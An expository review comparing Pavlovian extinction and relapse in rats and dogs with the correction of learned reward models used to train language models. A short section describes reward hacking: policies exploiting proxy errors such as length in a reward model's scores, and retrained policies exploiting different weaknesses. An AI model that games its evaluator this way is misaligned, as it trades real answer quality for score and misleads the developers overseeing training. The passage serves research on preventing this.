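# Extinction, spontaneous recovery and renewal: does correcting a learned evaluator erase the old error or suppress it?

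## Conditioning, extinction and learned reward models

Extinction is the decline of a learned response when the event it anticipates stops happening. Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who discovered conditioned responses, described extinction in 1927 and noted that the lost response tends to come back. Psychologists and neuroscientists still disagree about how much of the original learning survives. A similar question arises in artificial intelligence when developers train language models against a learned score of answer quality, find that the score is wrong in some respect, and try to correct it.

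Orsini, Yan and Maren (2013), in *Ensemble coding of context-dependent fear memory in the amygdala*, ran a typical fear experiment on twelve rats. On the first day, each rat heard a ten-second tone five times, each time with a two-second shock through the chamber floor. A rat that expects a shock freezes, stopping all movement except breathing, and the time it spends frozen measures its fear. A day later, eight of the rats heard the tone 45 times without shock in a second chamber, which had different lighting and a different smell. The other four sat in that chamber without hearing the tone. On the third day, every rat heard three tones in the second chamber and three in a third chamber, which it had visited before without tones or shocks.

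In the chamber where the tones had come without shock, the eight rats froze significantly less than the four controls. In the other chamber the two groups did not differ significantly, but four controls are too few to show that fear had returned in full. The 45 tones without shock had reduced freezing much more in the chamber where they were played than in the other, and this difference was statistically significant.

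The tone in this experiment is the cue, or conditioned stimulus, which acquires value by predicting something that matters to the animal. The shock is the outcome, or unconditioned stimulus, which matters without any learning. Extinction means both presenting the cue without the outcome until responding declines and the decline itself. The rats' response in the last chamber is an example of renewal, the return of an extinguished response when the animal meets the cue outside the context of extinction. Spontaneous recovery is the return of the response after time without further training. Reinstatement is its return after the animal has met the outcome alone, such as a few shocks with no tone. Rapid reacquisition is faster learning when the cue and outcome are paired again than when they were first paired. The psychologist Mark Bouton, in *Context, Ambiguity, and Unlearning* (2002), treats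 all four as routes to relapse, which is the usual word for any of them.

### Learning and performance

An experimenter observes freezing and has to infer memory from it. At the end of extinction, a rat that has lost the link between tone and shock behaves the same as a rat that has kept the link but doesn't act on it. In *Rethinking Extinction*, Dunsmoor, Niv and colleagues (2015) list several things that an animal or a person might have concluded by that point: the cue no longer predicts the outcome, it predicts the outcome less reliably than before, or it predicts the outcome as well as ever but something else is preventing the outcome for now. Any of these would produce the same fall in fear that day, but they imply different behaviour later.

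A known effect called protection from extinction fits the last possibility. If a second stimulus accompanies the cue throughout extinction, responding to the cue returns once that stimulus is gone, as though the animal had attributed the missing shock to the second stimulus. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* warns that in people, too, the loss of a fear response does not imply that the fear memory is resolved.

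How fast the response fades is also a poor guide to whether the original learning was erased. Dunsmoor and colleagues report that in rodents, the drop in fear within a session does not predict how much fear returns between sessions. Extinction might also weaken the emotional part of a memory but leave its sensory part intact, and an experimenter who records only freezing would miss the difference. Even the absence of relapse is weak evidence of erasure. Bouton describes experiments in which rats relearned an extinguished fear more slowly than they had first learned it, although other tests confirmed that the original learning was still there. He attributes the slow relearning to the rats continuing to retrieve the memory of extinction.

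### Suppression, erasure and partial erasure

Suppression means that the animal keeps the old learning but something new prevents its expression. This was Pavlov's view, and it is still the predominant one. Bouton compares the extinguished cue to an ambiguous word. "Fire!" means one thing in a cinema and another at a shooting range, and which meaning comes to mind depends on the surroundings. Suppression therefore predicts relapse whenever time, place or events make the cue's second meaning, learned in extinction, harder to retrieve. It also allows the old response to return at close to full strength under the right conditions.

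Erasure means that extinction undoes the change stored during the original learning. If erasure were complete, the response should not return after a delay, a move to another setting or a few shocks, and relearning should take about as long as the original learning. Partial erasure undoes only some of the change. It predicts that the response will return but stay below its original level, however favourable the conditions, and that relearning will be somewhat faster than the original learning.

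Complete erasure cannot be the general rule, since relapse after ordinary extinction is so common. Partial erasure is much harder to rule out. Dunsmoor and colleagues note that spontaneous recovery rarely reaches the original level and that the recovered response soon extinguishes again. A weakened memory would produce this pattern, but so would an intact memory under stronger suppression, and when they wrote there was no accepted positive sign of erasure. They also raise the possibility that extinction erases one aspect of a memory, inhibits a second and leaves a third untouched. If so, researchers would need to ask whether each aspect survived, rather than whether the memory as a whole did.

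The answer may also vary with the training schedule. *Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time* reports that rats showed moderate to strong relapse when extinction took place one to three days after conditioning, but little or none when it took place within ten minutes to an hour. An, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Amount of fear extinction changes its underlying mechanisms*, varied the amount of extinction and found signs of inhibition in the rat brain after one session and signs of erasure after repeated sessions. These results suggest that extinction can suppress the old learning or erase it, and the practical problem is to find out which a given procedure has done.

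### The cue's value as a learned evaluation

A rat finds shock bad without having to learn to, but it has to learn to find a tone bad. It learns to estimate how bad the tone is from how likely shock is to follow. The part of the rat's brain that holds this estimate is a learned evaluator, which is a learned part of a brain or an AI system that estimates how good or bad something is.

The innate response to the outcome acts as a check on this estimate. In the most influential account of conditioning, the gap between the predicted and the actual outcome drives learning. A shock that the tone did not predict raises the tone's value as a danger signal, and the absence of a predicted shock lowers it. The rat's reaction to shock itself does not change, so each trial tests the prediction against a standard that the rat did not have to learn.

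This kind of correction requires a prediction that fails. Dunsmoor and colleagues give the example of someone who fears heights but has never fallen. Another visit to a balcony without a fall violates no firm expectation, so the person learns little from it. The correction can also apply to the wrong stimulus. In protection from extinction, the missing shock changes what the animal expects from a second stimulus presented with the cue, and the cue's own value stays largely the same.

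### How a reward model works

Developers of language models have no equivalent of the shock to measure against. Nobody can write down a formula for a good story or a good reply to a distressed patient, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, an answer y⁺ that a person preferred and an answer y⁻ that the person rejected. A reward model is a network trained on these judgements to give any answer a single numerical score r.

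The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, give it in its standard form, which for a single prompt reads:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

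Two answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of about 73%, and a three-point lead gives it about 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

By the formula, each pair pushes on the two scores with a strength proportional to 1 − P, the probability that the model still gives to the wrong choice. This strength is 0.95 when the model ranks the pair wrongly by three points and 0.05 when it ranks the pair correctly by three points. The push closely resembles the prediction error that corrects the rat. Because it shrinks as the ranking improves, training nearly stops once the scores are correct by a comfortable margin, regardless of what the network still holds inside.

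However, a reward model typically receives its human judgements in advance, whereas a rat experiences the shock or its absence on every trial. The reward model's weights then stay fixed while developers use it to train the policy, the AI system that produces the answers. In the procedure that Baldo and colleagues used, the policy writes sixteen answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. No person looks at these answers during this training. Any feature that raises the score tends to become more common, whether or not it makes the answers better.

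A reward model makes a proxy error when it scores a feature highly although the feature does not improve the answer. Length is the best-known example. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for such errors by rewriting answers to change, as far as possible, only one feature. One original says in ten words that regular exercise helps the heart, the muscles and stress. The padded version says much the same with "cardiovascular system functionality" and "muscular fortification". The models they tested scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of such pairs. A strong preference is an error only where people do not share it. The models scored answers with list formatting higher in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked the lists too, and the models disagreed with human judges least on that feature.

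For the same reason, a bare correlation between length and score overstates the problem. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), the ordinary Bradley-Terry model's scores correlated with length at 0.533, but some of that correlation may be justified, since longer answers are sometimes more complete. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of removing the length preference more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

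The error can come from the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training examples in which people had chosen between answers. When only one answer used a list, people had picked it 65.5% of the time. An imbalance like this gives a network a simple rule to learn.

### Three ways to correct a reward model

The least invasive repair leaves the reward model alone and adds a correction on top of its score. For length, the simplest version is

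r′(y) = r(y) − α × length(y)

where α sets the size of the penalty. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) reports a trial of a length penalty with α at 0.001, the most effective of the settings tried. Answers became only a little shorter, and performance fell. Baldo and colleagues use a more flexible correction: a second language model looks for bad habits that the score seems to reward and writes a penalty for each, and a third model checks every answer against the list. In either design the old error survives whole, because nobody has touched the weights that produce it. This is suppression by construction. Take the penalty away and the old scores return exactly, with no need for an experiment to find out. The point has practical weight in the second design, which drops a penalty once a sample of answers no longer triggers it. The reward model's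 preference for that habit is then as strong as it ever was.

Fine-tuning goes further by training the existing reward model, from its current weights, on pairs that contradict the error. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this with pairs in which the rejected answer had been rewritten to be, for example, longer or vaguer, and the errors shrank but did not disappear. The effect of fine-tuning on the stored error is an open question, unlike the effect of a penalty. The new training starts from the weights that carried the error and, as the formula implies, changes them little once the model ranks the new pairs correctly. It could reverse all or part of the old change, or add something that cancels it only on inputs like the new pairs. Extinction withholds the outcome, whereas relabelling a pair trains the model on the opposite preference. Relabelling is therefore closer to counterconditioning, in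 which a tone that used to predict shock comes to predict food. Bouton reports that the old fear can return after counterconditioning too.

The most thorough repair is to train a new reward model on relabelled or rebalanced data. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes balancing the preference data for length. It also describes a different method, ODIN, which splits the score into a quality part and a length part, then discards the length part before training the policy. A model that does not start from the old reward model's weights cannot keep the old error in them. It can still learn the same error again if the data still favour it, which would look like relapse from the outside even though no stored error had been recovered.

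The old evaluator can also influence the data used to correct it. When Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model, they added about 15,000 pairs to the original 30,000 or so. For each new pair, they chose a preferred answer that triggered no penalty and that the old reward model had scored in its top quarter.

An ordinary accuracy test would not distinguish these residues. Baldo and colleagues' original reward model matched the human choices 78.48% of the time, and the retrained one matched them 78.61% of the time on the same test set, yet the policies trained against the two models exploited mostly different weaknesses.

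## Behavioural experiments on the return of extinguished responses

### Recovery with time

In *Conditioned Reflexes*, Pavlov (1927) describes demonstrating spontaneous recovery during a lecture. He used a dog that had learned to salivate to a metronome because food used to follow it. He ran the metronome for 30 seconds at a time, at two-minute intervals, without giving food. On the last of these trials, the dog took 13 seconds to start salivating and produced 3 drops. When he ran the metronome again 23 minutes later, the dog started after 5 seconds and produced 6 drops.

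Pavlov concluded that extinction could not have destroyed the connection between the metronome and food, because the response came back without retraining. He also rejected the idea that the salivary system had tired, because the glands keep secreting at full strength as long as food follows the signal. He therefore attributed extinction to inhibition, an active process that holds the response back.

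An experiment in Pavlov's laboratory convinced him that extinction can deepen with no visible change in the response. His colleague Perelzweig trained a dog with a combination of touch and cold as the signal for acid in the mouth. Cold alone produced no saliva, but after it was presented three times without acid, touch alone no longer produced any. Pavlov called this "silent extinction beyond the zero" and proposed to measure its depth by how long the response took to recover. Two dogs that have both stopped salivating may therefore differ a good deal in how far their extinction has gone.

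He also made the stronger claim that every fully established response eventually returns to full strength. Results from his own laboratory were less clear-cut. Macmillan's *Extinction and spontaneous recovery of conditioned salivation*, a textbook figure based on those results, describes an animal that saw meat powder out of reach every three minutes. Salivation had stopped by the fifth and sixth presentations and only partly returned after a two-hour break.

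Two hours may be too short a delay to show how fully an extinguished response can return. Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, gave rats seven pairings of a tone with shock and, an hour later, 20 tones without shock. Separate groups then heard the tone again after 0, 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 or 14 days. Every test without shock is itself an extinction trial, so testing the same rats repeatedly would have reduced their recovery. Freezing rose gradually with the delay, and recovery reached 100% by day 10. Fear can also grow with time on its own, but control rats that had no extinction showed that such growth did not explain the rise. When Quirk extinguished the recovered fear a second time, it faded faster than before, which showed that the rats had kept some memory of extinction even though their fear had returned completely.

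*Different mechanisms of fear extinction dependent on length of time* reports that extinction within an hour of conditioning leaves little or no relapse, but Quirk's rats began extinction after one hour and their fear returned fully. If both results are sound, early extinction does not reliably erase the fear, and some other difference in the procedures must determine whether it returns.

Comparing separate groups also has a weakness, because a rat that waits 14 days for its test is further in time from its original training as well as from extinction. The psychologist Robert Rescorla avoided this problem by comparing two cues in the same animal. He trained both cues together, extinguished one early and the other shortly before the test, and then tested both in one session. The animals responded more to the cue extinguished earlier. Age, hunger and time since training were the same for both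 cues, so they cannot explain the difference. However, the gap between training and extinction still differed between the cues.

*A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* covers 242 studies, most of which tested for recovery about 24 hours after extinction. It suggests that this delay might produce the strongest effects, which would be odd if human fear recovered as gradually as fear did in Quirk's rats. The reviewers could not calculate an average effect because nearly every study added its own manipulation and researchers scored recovery differently, some against fear at the end of extinction and others against fear during training. The review therefore leaves open how much fear typically returns after a day or a month.

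### Renewal

Changing a rat's chamber is easier to control than changing the time since extinction, because other things also change as the days pass. Bouton describes an experiment by Crombag and Shaham in which rats pressed a lever for infusions of heroin and cocaine. After ten sessions the drug stopped, and the rats had 20 more sessions in which pressing produced nothing. Some had these sessions in the original chamber and some in a different one, and pressing declined at the same rate in both groups. The experimenters then tested all the rats in the original chamber, still without the drug. Those that had undergone extinction in the different chamber now pressed about as much as they had at the beginning of extinction.

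This is an ABA design. The letters name the contexts of training, extinction and test, in that order. In an ABC design, the test takes place in a third context, as in Orsini and colleagues' work with rats. In an AAB design, training and extinction share a context and only the test takes place in a new one.

More extinction does not reliably prevent renewal. In one of Bouton's experiments, eight pairings of cue and shock preceded 84 trials without shock. Fear had disappeared after about 20 of those trials, but it still came back in the training context. Other researchers found no less ABA renewal after 100 extinction trials than after 20. These results are hard to reconcile with the signs of erasure that An and colleagues saw in the rat brain after repeated sessions. Old memories also seem to be subject to renewal. *Robust renewal after extinction of remotely acquired Pavlovian conditioning*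 reports the effect in rats whose extinction began long after their training.

For years AAB was the form of renewal in doubt. Two experiments in Bouton's laboratory had not found it, although an equipment failure left one with only four animals in the group that could have shown it. Bouton and Ricker (1994), in *Renewal of extinguished responding in a second context*, set out to test the effect fairly. Sixteen rats learned to press a lever for food in two chambers with different floors, walls and smells (vinegar or Vicks VapoRub). Over three days, in chamber A only, the rats had 12 one-minute periods of darkness, each followed by a shock. They then had 32 such periods in chamber A without shock. They spent as much time pressing the lever in chamber B as in chamber A, so both were familiar.

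Bouton and Ricker measured fear by how far the darkness interrupted lever pressing:

suppression ratio = x / (x + y)

where x is the number of presses during the minute of darkness and y the number in the minute before it. A rat that ignores the darkness scores 0.5 and a rat that stops pressing altogether scores 0. By the end of training the average was 0.15, which corresponds to about 7 presses in the dark for every 40 in the light. By the last extinction trial it was no longer distinguishable from 0.5. When the lights then went out in chamber B, the rats suppressed their pressing significantly more than they did in chamber A, and the difference was there on the very first test trial.

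Bouton and Ricker repeated the experiment with food because darkness in an unusual place might have merely startled the rats, which would also have stopped them pressing. Twenty-two rats heard a tone before food arrived in a cup and learned to put their heads in the cup when it sounded. They did this about 10.5 times per tone at the end of training, and 0.36 times after 72 tones without food. The rats responded more to the tone in the second chamber than in the first. Startle cannot explain this result, because a startled rat would visit the cup less often.

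Renewal is strongest in the ABA design, weaker in ABC, and weakest and least reliable in AAB. Paskewitz, Stoddard and Jones (2022), in *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models*, note that both ABA and ABC produced more renewal than AAB in direct comparisons. In both ABC and AAB, the animal is tested outside the training context, so the difference between them has to come from where extinction happened. Extinction seems to carry over better to new places when it happened where the animal first learned the response. Renewal is stronger in ABA than in ABC, which suggests that the training context itself helps to bring the response back. But the response also returns in ABC and AAB, so leaving the place of extinction can be enough.

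An experiment that Paskewitz and colleagues describe showed that rats learn something about each cue in the particular place where it was extinguished. It tested a simpler explanation of the results above, in which the animal need not remember anything special about the cue. The extinction chamber may have become a safety signal that reduces fear of any cue, and the training chamber a danger signal that increases it. Rats underwent extinction with one cue in one chamber and another cue in a second chamber. Some were then tested with each cue in its own extinction chamber, and the others with the cues swapped. Both chambers had a history of extinction, so under the simpler explanation the two groups should have been equally afraid, but the rats with the swapped cues were more afraid.

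### Reinstatement

After a rat's fear of a tone has been extinguished, a few shocks without the tone are enough to bring the fear back, even if the tone is next played a day later. Pavlov had similarly noticed that a single taste of the food or acid often restored a dog's salivation to full strength if extinction had not gone far.

Bouton's experiments suggest that reinstatement depends on where the shocks occur, rather than on the shocks reviving the memory of the tone's meaning. His rats showed reinstatement only if they received the shocks in the chamber where he later tested the tone. The more they feared that chamber, the more their fear of the tone returned. If they spent long enough in the chamber after the shocks without receiving more, the effect disappeared.

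*Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, by Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, reports a comparison that rules out explaining this effect as fear of the chamber simply added to fear of the tone. Bouton trained rats to fear one cue strongly and then extinguished that fear, and gave them only a little training with another cue, so that they feared both equally little. Making the chamber dangerous raised fear of the extinguished cue but had no effect on fear of the other. The two cues had the same current value but different histories, so a test of current value alone would not have distinguished them.

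The rule about the test chamber has exceptions. Westbrook and co-workers found that shocks in the extinction chamber can bring back fear of the tone elsewhere, apparently because the rat has linked the tone to that chamber, which the shocks have now made aversive. In another experiment, rats spent time in a chamber where they had once been shocked, and were then tested with an extinguished cue in a third chamber. They were afraid of the cue when tested two minutes later, but not when tested 24 hours later. The fearful state itself may have revived their fear of the cue, since the rats had also been afraid when they first learned about it.

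### Reacquisition, fast and slow

Pairing the cue with the outcome again restores the response, so the useful measure is how quickly it returns. Napier and colleagues, whose work Bouton describes, trained rabbits to blink at a signal, extinguished the blink and trained them again. The second training went significantly faster than training with a new cue. The design ruled out spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as the cause. Something from the original training had made the new pairings more effective.

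In *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, male rats likewise relearned an extinguished fear of a chamber faster than they had first acquired it. The number and length of the extinction sessions made no difference within the range tested. Yet relearning can be slower than the original learning, as in Bouton's fear experiments. He lists similar cases from taste aversion, where an animal learns to avoid a flavour paired with illness, and links slow relearning especially to many extinction trials. In experiments with food, relearning was slow when many extinction trials followed only a few training trials.

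These results can be reconciled if the speed of relearning depends on more than how much of the memory survived. Bouton and Ricker mixed trials with and without food after extinction, and their rats responded more strongly just after a trial with food than just after one without it. During training, one rewarded trial had usually followed another, so a recent reward was part of the training context. The first new pairing can therefore have the same effect as a return to the old chamber. If other features of the situation still match those of extinction, the animal relearns slowly even though the old memory is intact.

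Bouton and other co-workers later tested a prediction that follows from this. If pairings occasionally occur during extinction, a recent pairing should no longer be a clear sign that training has resumed. Rats that received food on one in eight extinction trials responded more during extinction than rats that received none. But they relearned more slowly, and a single pairing no longer restored the old level of responding on the next trial.

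### The cue with two meanings

Bouton explains all four forms of relapse by proposing that extinction leaves the cue ambiguous and that the context determines its meaning. In Bouton and Ricker's diagram of this account, training builds a link from the cue to the outcome. Extinction leaves that link intact and adds a second, inhibitory link. A gate controls the inhibitory link and opens only when the cue and the extinction context are both present. In any other context the gate stays shut and the response returns. The original link depends only on the cue, which is why moving an animal to a new chamber after training often weakens the response little or not at all.

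The second thing an animal learns about a cue depends on context much more than the first. The better-supported explanation is that context matters when a cue acquires a new meaning that contradicts an earlier one, which would make extinction fragile because it corrects earlier learning. Another possible explanation is that inhibition is simply more fragile than excitation. *Contextual control of first- and second-learned excitation* (2009) reviews experiments that count against this second explanation. When an animal learns from the start that a stimulus signals the absence of food, that knowledge transfers to another context without loss.

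Spontaneous recovery fits the scheme only if the passage of time counts as a change of context. That assumption could easily be used to explain any result, but Bouton and his colleagues have tested it. One method was to present a brief stimulus between extinction trials and again just before the final test. This reduced both spontaneous recovery and renewal, as expected if both effects come from a failure to retrieve the memory of extinction. In another experiment, responding recovered more in animals that experienced both a delay and a change of chamber than in animals that experienced only one of them.

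The most direct test varied the spacing of the trials. Bouton and colleagues describe rats that had extinction trials four minutes apart and showed recovery when the next trial came after 16 minutes. Rats whose extinction trials had always been 16 minutes apart showed none after the same wait. These results fit the idea that rats treat the interval as part of the context. However, changing the interval from 16 minutes to four produced no recovery, even though the interval had changed just as much. Time seems to act as a context, but an imperfect one, and the human review describes the mechanism of spontaneous recovery as less clear than that of the other forms.

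An animal's internal state can also serve as a context. Rats that underwent extinction on a tranquilliser became afraid again when they encountered the cue without the drug. *Connecting extinction learning in the laboratory and the wild* (Anselme and Güntürkün, 2026) describes renewal in a deep neural network that simulated an animal moving about a platform through the three phases of an ABA experiment. The designers had not programmed the effect or given the network any signal that part of the context had changed. Renewal occurred only when the network used experience replay, a procedure in which it trains again on stored past episodes.

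### How much of the original learning survives

Relapse is evidence against complete erasure, but it does not show that all of the original learning survives. Andrew Delamater and Frederick Westbrook argued in a 2014 review that partial erasure combined with new inhibition would explain the same effects.

Rats can show the same pattern of freezing across chambers whether or not extinction erased part of the original learning. Suppose training gives a cue a strength of 10 in each of two rats. In the first rat, extinction erases nothing and adds 10 units of inhibition, 4 of which carry over to other chambers. In the second, extinction erases 4 of the original units and adds 6 units of inhibition, none of which carry over. Both rats then have a net strength of zero in the extinction chamber and 6 in any other chamber. Measuring freezing in these two places therefore cannot tell the rats apart,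 even though the second has lost 40% of what it learned.

If an experimenter could remove all the inhibition, the first rat would return to 10 and the second would stay at 6, so it matters how complete recovery can be. Quirk's rats reached 100%. Bouton reports that in his laboratory, responding on the first trial of a spontaneous recovery test can be as strong as it was at the end of conditioning, although usually not on the second trial. The rats trained with heroin and cocaine also came close to their starting level. But Dunsmoor and colleagues considered full recovery rare, and in a fear experiment by Bouton and King, renewed fear stayed below the level in animals that had never undergone extinction.

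The comparison with animals that never underwent extinction is the stricter one, since it controls for the effects of time and handling on the response. But even full recovery by that standard does not rule out partial erasure. Paskewitz and colleagues assume, as is usual in this field, that fear behaviour rises with the expectation of shock only up to a maximum, such as freezing all of the time. If training raised the expectation well above the level that produces maximum freezing, extinction could erase part of the learning and the rat would still freeze as much as before. Complete recovery is therefore better evidence against partial erasure when the original response was moderate.

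In a review with Westbrook and others, Bouton interpreted the incomplete recovery he found with King to mean that extinction is only partly specific to its context. Some of it may generalise from one chamber to another, as the inhibition does in the first imaginary rat, or some component of it may not depend on context at all. This explanation is reasonable and consistent with the suppression account, but it does not refute partial erasure, because erasure would also be a component of extinction that does not depend on context.

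Better evidence comes from experiments that test for a specific piece of the original learning rather than the overall strength of a response. Rescorla trained rats, for example, to press a lever for food pellets and pull a chain for sugar. After extinction, one reward was made unattractive, say by making the rat ill after eating it. If the pellets were the reward affected and the rat then pressed the lever less than it pulled the chain, it must still have known which action used to produce which reward. A general reluctance to respond, or a general memory of being rewarded there, would have affected both actions equally.

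Rescorla (1993) reported that the link between an action and its reward persists after extinction, as does the link between a signal and its reward. He then examined both in the same animals. A signal for one food normally raises an animal's efforts to get that food more than its efforts to get a different one, and this specific effect can survive extinction treatments that weaken the animal's ordinary response to the signal. In these experiments, extinction seems to change a connection between the signal and the response, which comes to inhibit the response while knowledge of the reward remains.

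Rescorla saw a gap in his own argument. Making a reward unattractive takes several days, and an association weakened by extinction might recover spontaneously in that time, so the test would not detect the earlier weakening. Rescorla (1996) addressed this problem in *Response-outcome associations remain functional through interference treatments* and concluded that the associations remain functional through extinction and through training in which a different reward replaces the old one.

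This is the strongest behavioural case for suppression, and it answers Delamater and Westbrook for the kind of knowledge it tests. A rat can stop responding with no detectable loss in its knowledge of which reward follows what. But the experiments used food and measured whether the animal could still tell two rewards apart. How bad a tone seems to a frightened rat is a matter of degree, and that emotional value could fade while the rat's factual knowledge stayed exact. Behavioural experiments therefore leave open how much of a fear memory, if any, is erased, and answering that requires experiments on the cells that carry the memory.

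### Relapse where rewards come and go

Anselme and Güntürkün argue that relapse looks like a fault, as laboratory researchers often treat it, only because the experimenter has arranged for the food never to come back. The rat therefore gains nothing by pressing the lever again. In the wild, food often comes back. Bumblebees, egrets, elephants and pumas leave a feeding place when it is exhausted and visit it again later, a habit ecologists call traplining. Hummingbirds and bumblebees can remember how long ago they visited a flower and time their return accordingly. An animal that erased the value of empty flowers would have to rediscover them each time they refilled.

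On this account, each form of relapse has a counterpart in the wild. Returning to a depleted patch after a delay resembles spontaneous recovery. Reinstatement resembles what happens when an animal that has given up searching finds a single piece of food and starts searching again, because one piece may mean more nearby. Guppies that feed near the surface fled to deeper water when researchers flew an artificial bird over them, and came back up once it had gone. Anselme and Güntürkün liken this to ABA renewal but concede that the match is loose. The bird matters to a guppy from the start, whereas the smell of vinegar in a test chamber means nothing to a rat until something happens there.

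The account also makes sense of how relapse changes with experience. Rats can go on showing spontaneous recovery after more than a hundred extinction attempts, but the recoveries get smaller. Predators similarly spend less time in an area as each visit yields fewer prey. After repeated extinctions, some of Pavlov's dogs stopped salivating after a single trial without food. An animal risks little by revisiting a place that has refilled before, but each time it finds the place empty, another visit becomes less likely to be worthwhile.

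Most of these examples concern foraging, and they are analogies from separate studies, so they do not show that natural selection shaped relapse for this purpose. Similar reasoning may apply to fear, since a few minutes of needless freezing harm a rat less than one missed predator. On this argument, animals should keep enough of an old evaluation to try it again, but they need not keep all of it. A bumblebee that returns to an empty flower needs to remember where the flower is and that it once held nectar, but it can expect nectar less strongly than it did on the day it found some.

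## Experiments on what extinction changes in the brain

Neuroscientists have tried to find out how much of a fear memory survives extinction by examining the cells that carry it. Some mark the cells that were active while an animal learned, then switch them on after extinction to see whether the fear comes back. Others measure whether extinction has weakened the connections that learning strengthened. Switching on marked cells has mostly produced evidence for suppression, while measuring connections has produced most of the evidence for erasure. This is partly because switching on old cells can only reveal learning that has survived, and measuring one set of connections will miss a memory stored in another.

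### The circuit for learned fear

Sepahvand, Power and colleagues (2023), in *The Basolateral Amygdala*, describe how a tone comes to cause freezing. The lateral amygdala, a small region deep in each side of the brain, receives signals about the tone from the thalamus and the auditory cortex, as well as signals about the shock. When the two coincide, the synapses (junctions between cells) that carry the tone signal grow stronger. The tone alone can then excite the lateral amygdala and the neighbouring basal amygdala. These drive the central amygdala, which triggers freezing.

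The intercalated cells, which sit in small clusters between the basal and central amygdala, can hold this response back by inhibiting the central amygdala. The infralimbic cortex, an area near the front of the rat's brain, excites cells in the basal amygdala that excite the intercalated cells. The hippocampus stores memories of places, so it is the most likely source of information about whether the rat is in the training or extinction chamber.

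If extinction erases the fear, the strengthened synapses in the lateral amygdala should weaken again, whereas if it suppresses the fear, they should stay strong while the infralimbic cortex and the intercalated cells become more active. The suppressing pathway can lower fear by itself. Rats that had never undergone extinction froze little when experimenters electrically stimulated the infralimbic cortex as the tone played.

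### Tagging cells and switching them on

Researchers usually tag cells using c-Fos, a gene that neurons turn on for a while after strong activity. Hassell, Arellano Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Hippocampal ensembles regulate circuit-induced relapse of extinguished fear*, injected two viruses into the rat hippocampus. The first makes recently active cells produce a switch protein. The second carries the gene for an artificial receptor, which a cell can make only when the switch protein is active. Doxycycline, an antibiotic in the rats' food, blocks the switch protein. The experimenters removed it from the food a day or two before the session they wanted to study and put it back right after, so cells active in that period made the receptor and kept it. Days later, the experimenters could excite those cells by injecting a drug that acts on the receptor. Other laboratories use a light-sensitive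 protein instead of the receptor and excite the cells with light from an optical fibre.

The method also tags some cells that responded to something other than the lesson, because a rat does many things in the day or two without doxycycline. In *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward*, Colón, Famuyide and Eisch (2026) therefore call a group of tagged cells an engram, the physical trace of a memory, only if silencing the cells impairs the memory and exciting them is enough to evoke it.

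In 2019, Lacagnina and colleagues applied both kinds of manipulation to extinction in mice that had learned to fear a chamber. Recalling the fear and recalling its extinction engaged distinct groups of cells in the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Exciting the cells tagged during conditioning made the mice freeze again after extinction, while exciting those tagged in the chamber once the fear had been extinguished suppressed its spontaneous recovery. This is close to Bouton's account, in which an animal has two memories of one place and its behaviour depends on which is active.

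The two groups may not be wholly independent, though. Colón and colleagues also cite work by Khalaf and co-workers in which the original fear cells actively contributed to the extinction of fears that were already old when extinction began. Extinction would not require those cells if it only formed a separate memory.

### Bringing back fear of an extinguished tone

Hassell and colleagues extended the work to fear of a tone, using 102 rats in four experiments. For the central test, they tagged hippocampal cells while rats learned to fear the tone in one chamber, then extinguished the fear in another chamber by playing the tone 45 times. They excluded seven rats that had failed to learn the fear or to lose it. A day after extinction, seven of the remaining rats received the drug that excites the tagged cells, and nine received an injection without it. To control for the effects of the drug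 itself, the researchers also gave it before the test to eight rats that had explored the first chamber without shocks during tagging.

All the rats then heard the tone in the extinction chamber. The rats with excited fear cells froze more than those injected without the drug (p = 0.036) and more than those that had never been shocked. The three groups did not differ in the ten minutes before the first tone, so exciting the cells changed how the rats responded to the tone and did not frighten them in itself.

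In renewal, a return to the training chamber has much the same effect as activating the tagged cells, so those cells may have carried a memory of the chamber, with the tone's value stored elsewhere. If so, the experiment was an artificial form of ABA renewal. The experiment shows that activity in the hippocampus is enough to bring back the fear, but it does not measure how much of the tone's original value was left.

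The experiment did not include rats that had learned and lost the fear but carried tags from a neutral experience. This control would have been useful because any artificial burst of activity in the hippocampus might make a familiar chamber seem strange, and a strange chamber is often enough to bring extinguished fear back. Hassell and colleagues argued against this possibility, citing another of their experiments.

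In that experiment, the researchers tagged the cells that were active while rats recalled extinction. They then provoked a relapse by silencing the nucleus reuniens, a part of the thalamus that coordinates the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus. Silencing it brings fear back even in the extinction chamber. Thirteen rats received the silencing drug and fifteen received salt water, and every rat was tested both with and without its tagged cells excited. Exciting the extinction cells reduced the relapse (p = 0.030). If the artificial activity had merely made the chamber seem strange, it should have made the relapse worse.

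The team also tested whether this kind of relapse needs a memory of the training chamber. Just before conditioning, they gave 6 rats a drug that blocks new learning in the hippocampus. These rats later feared the chamber less than 7 controls did, but their fear of the tone was normal. The team then trained another 37 rats, in four groups of eight to ten, with or without the drug, and extinguished their fear. Silencing the nucleus reuniens brought the fear back only in rats that had been able to learn about the chamber. Whether ordinary renewal depends on the same memory remains untested, although earlier researchers found that inactivating the hippocampus reduces renewal.

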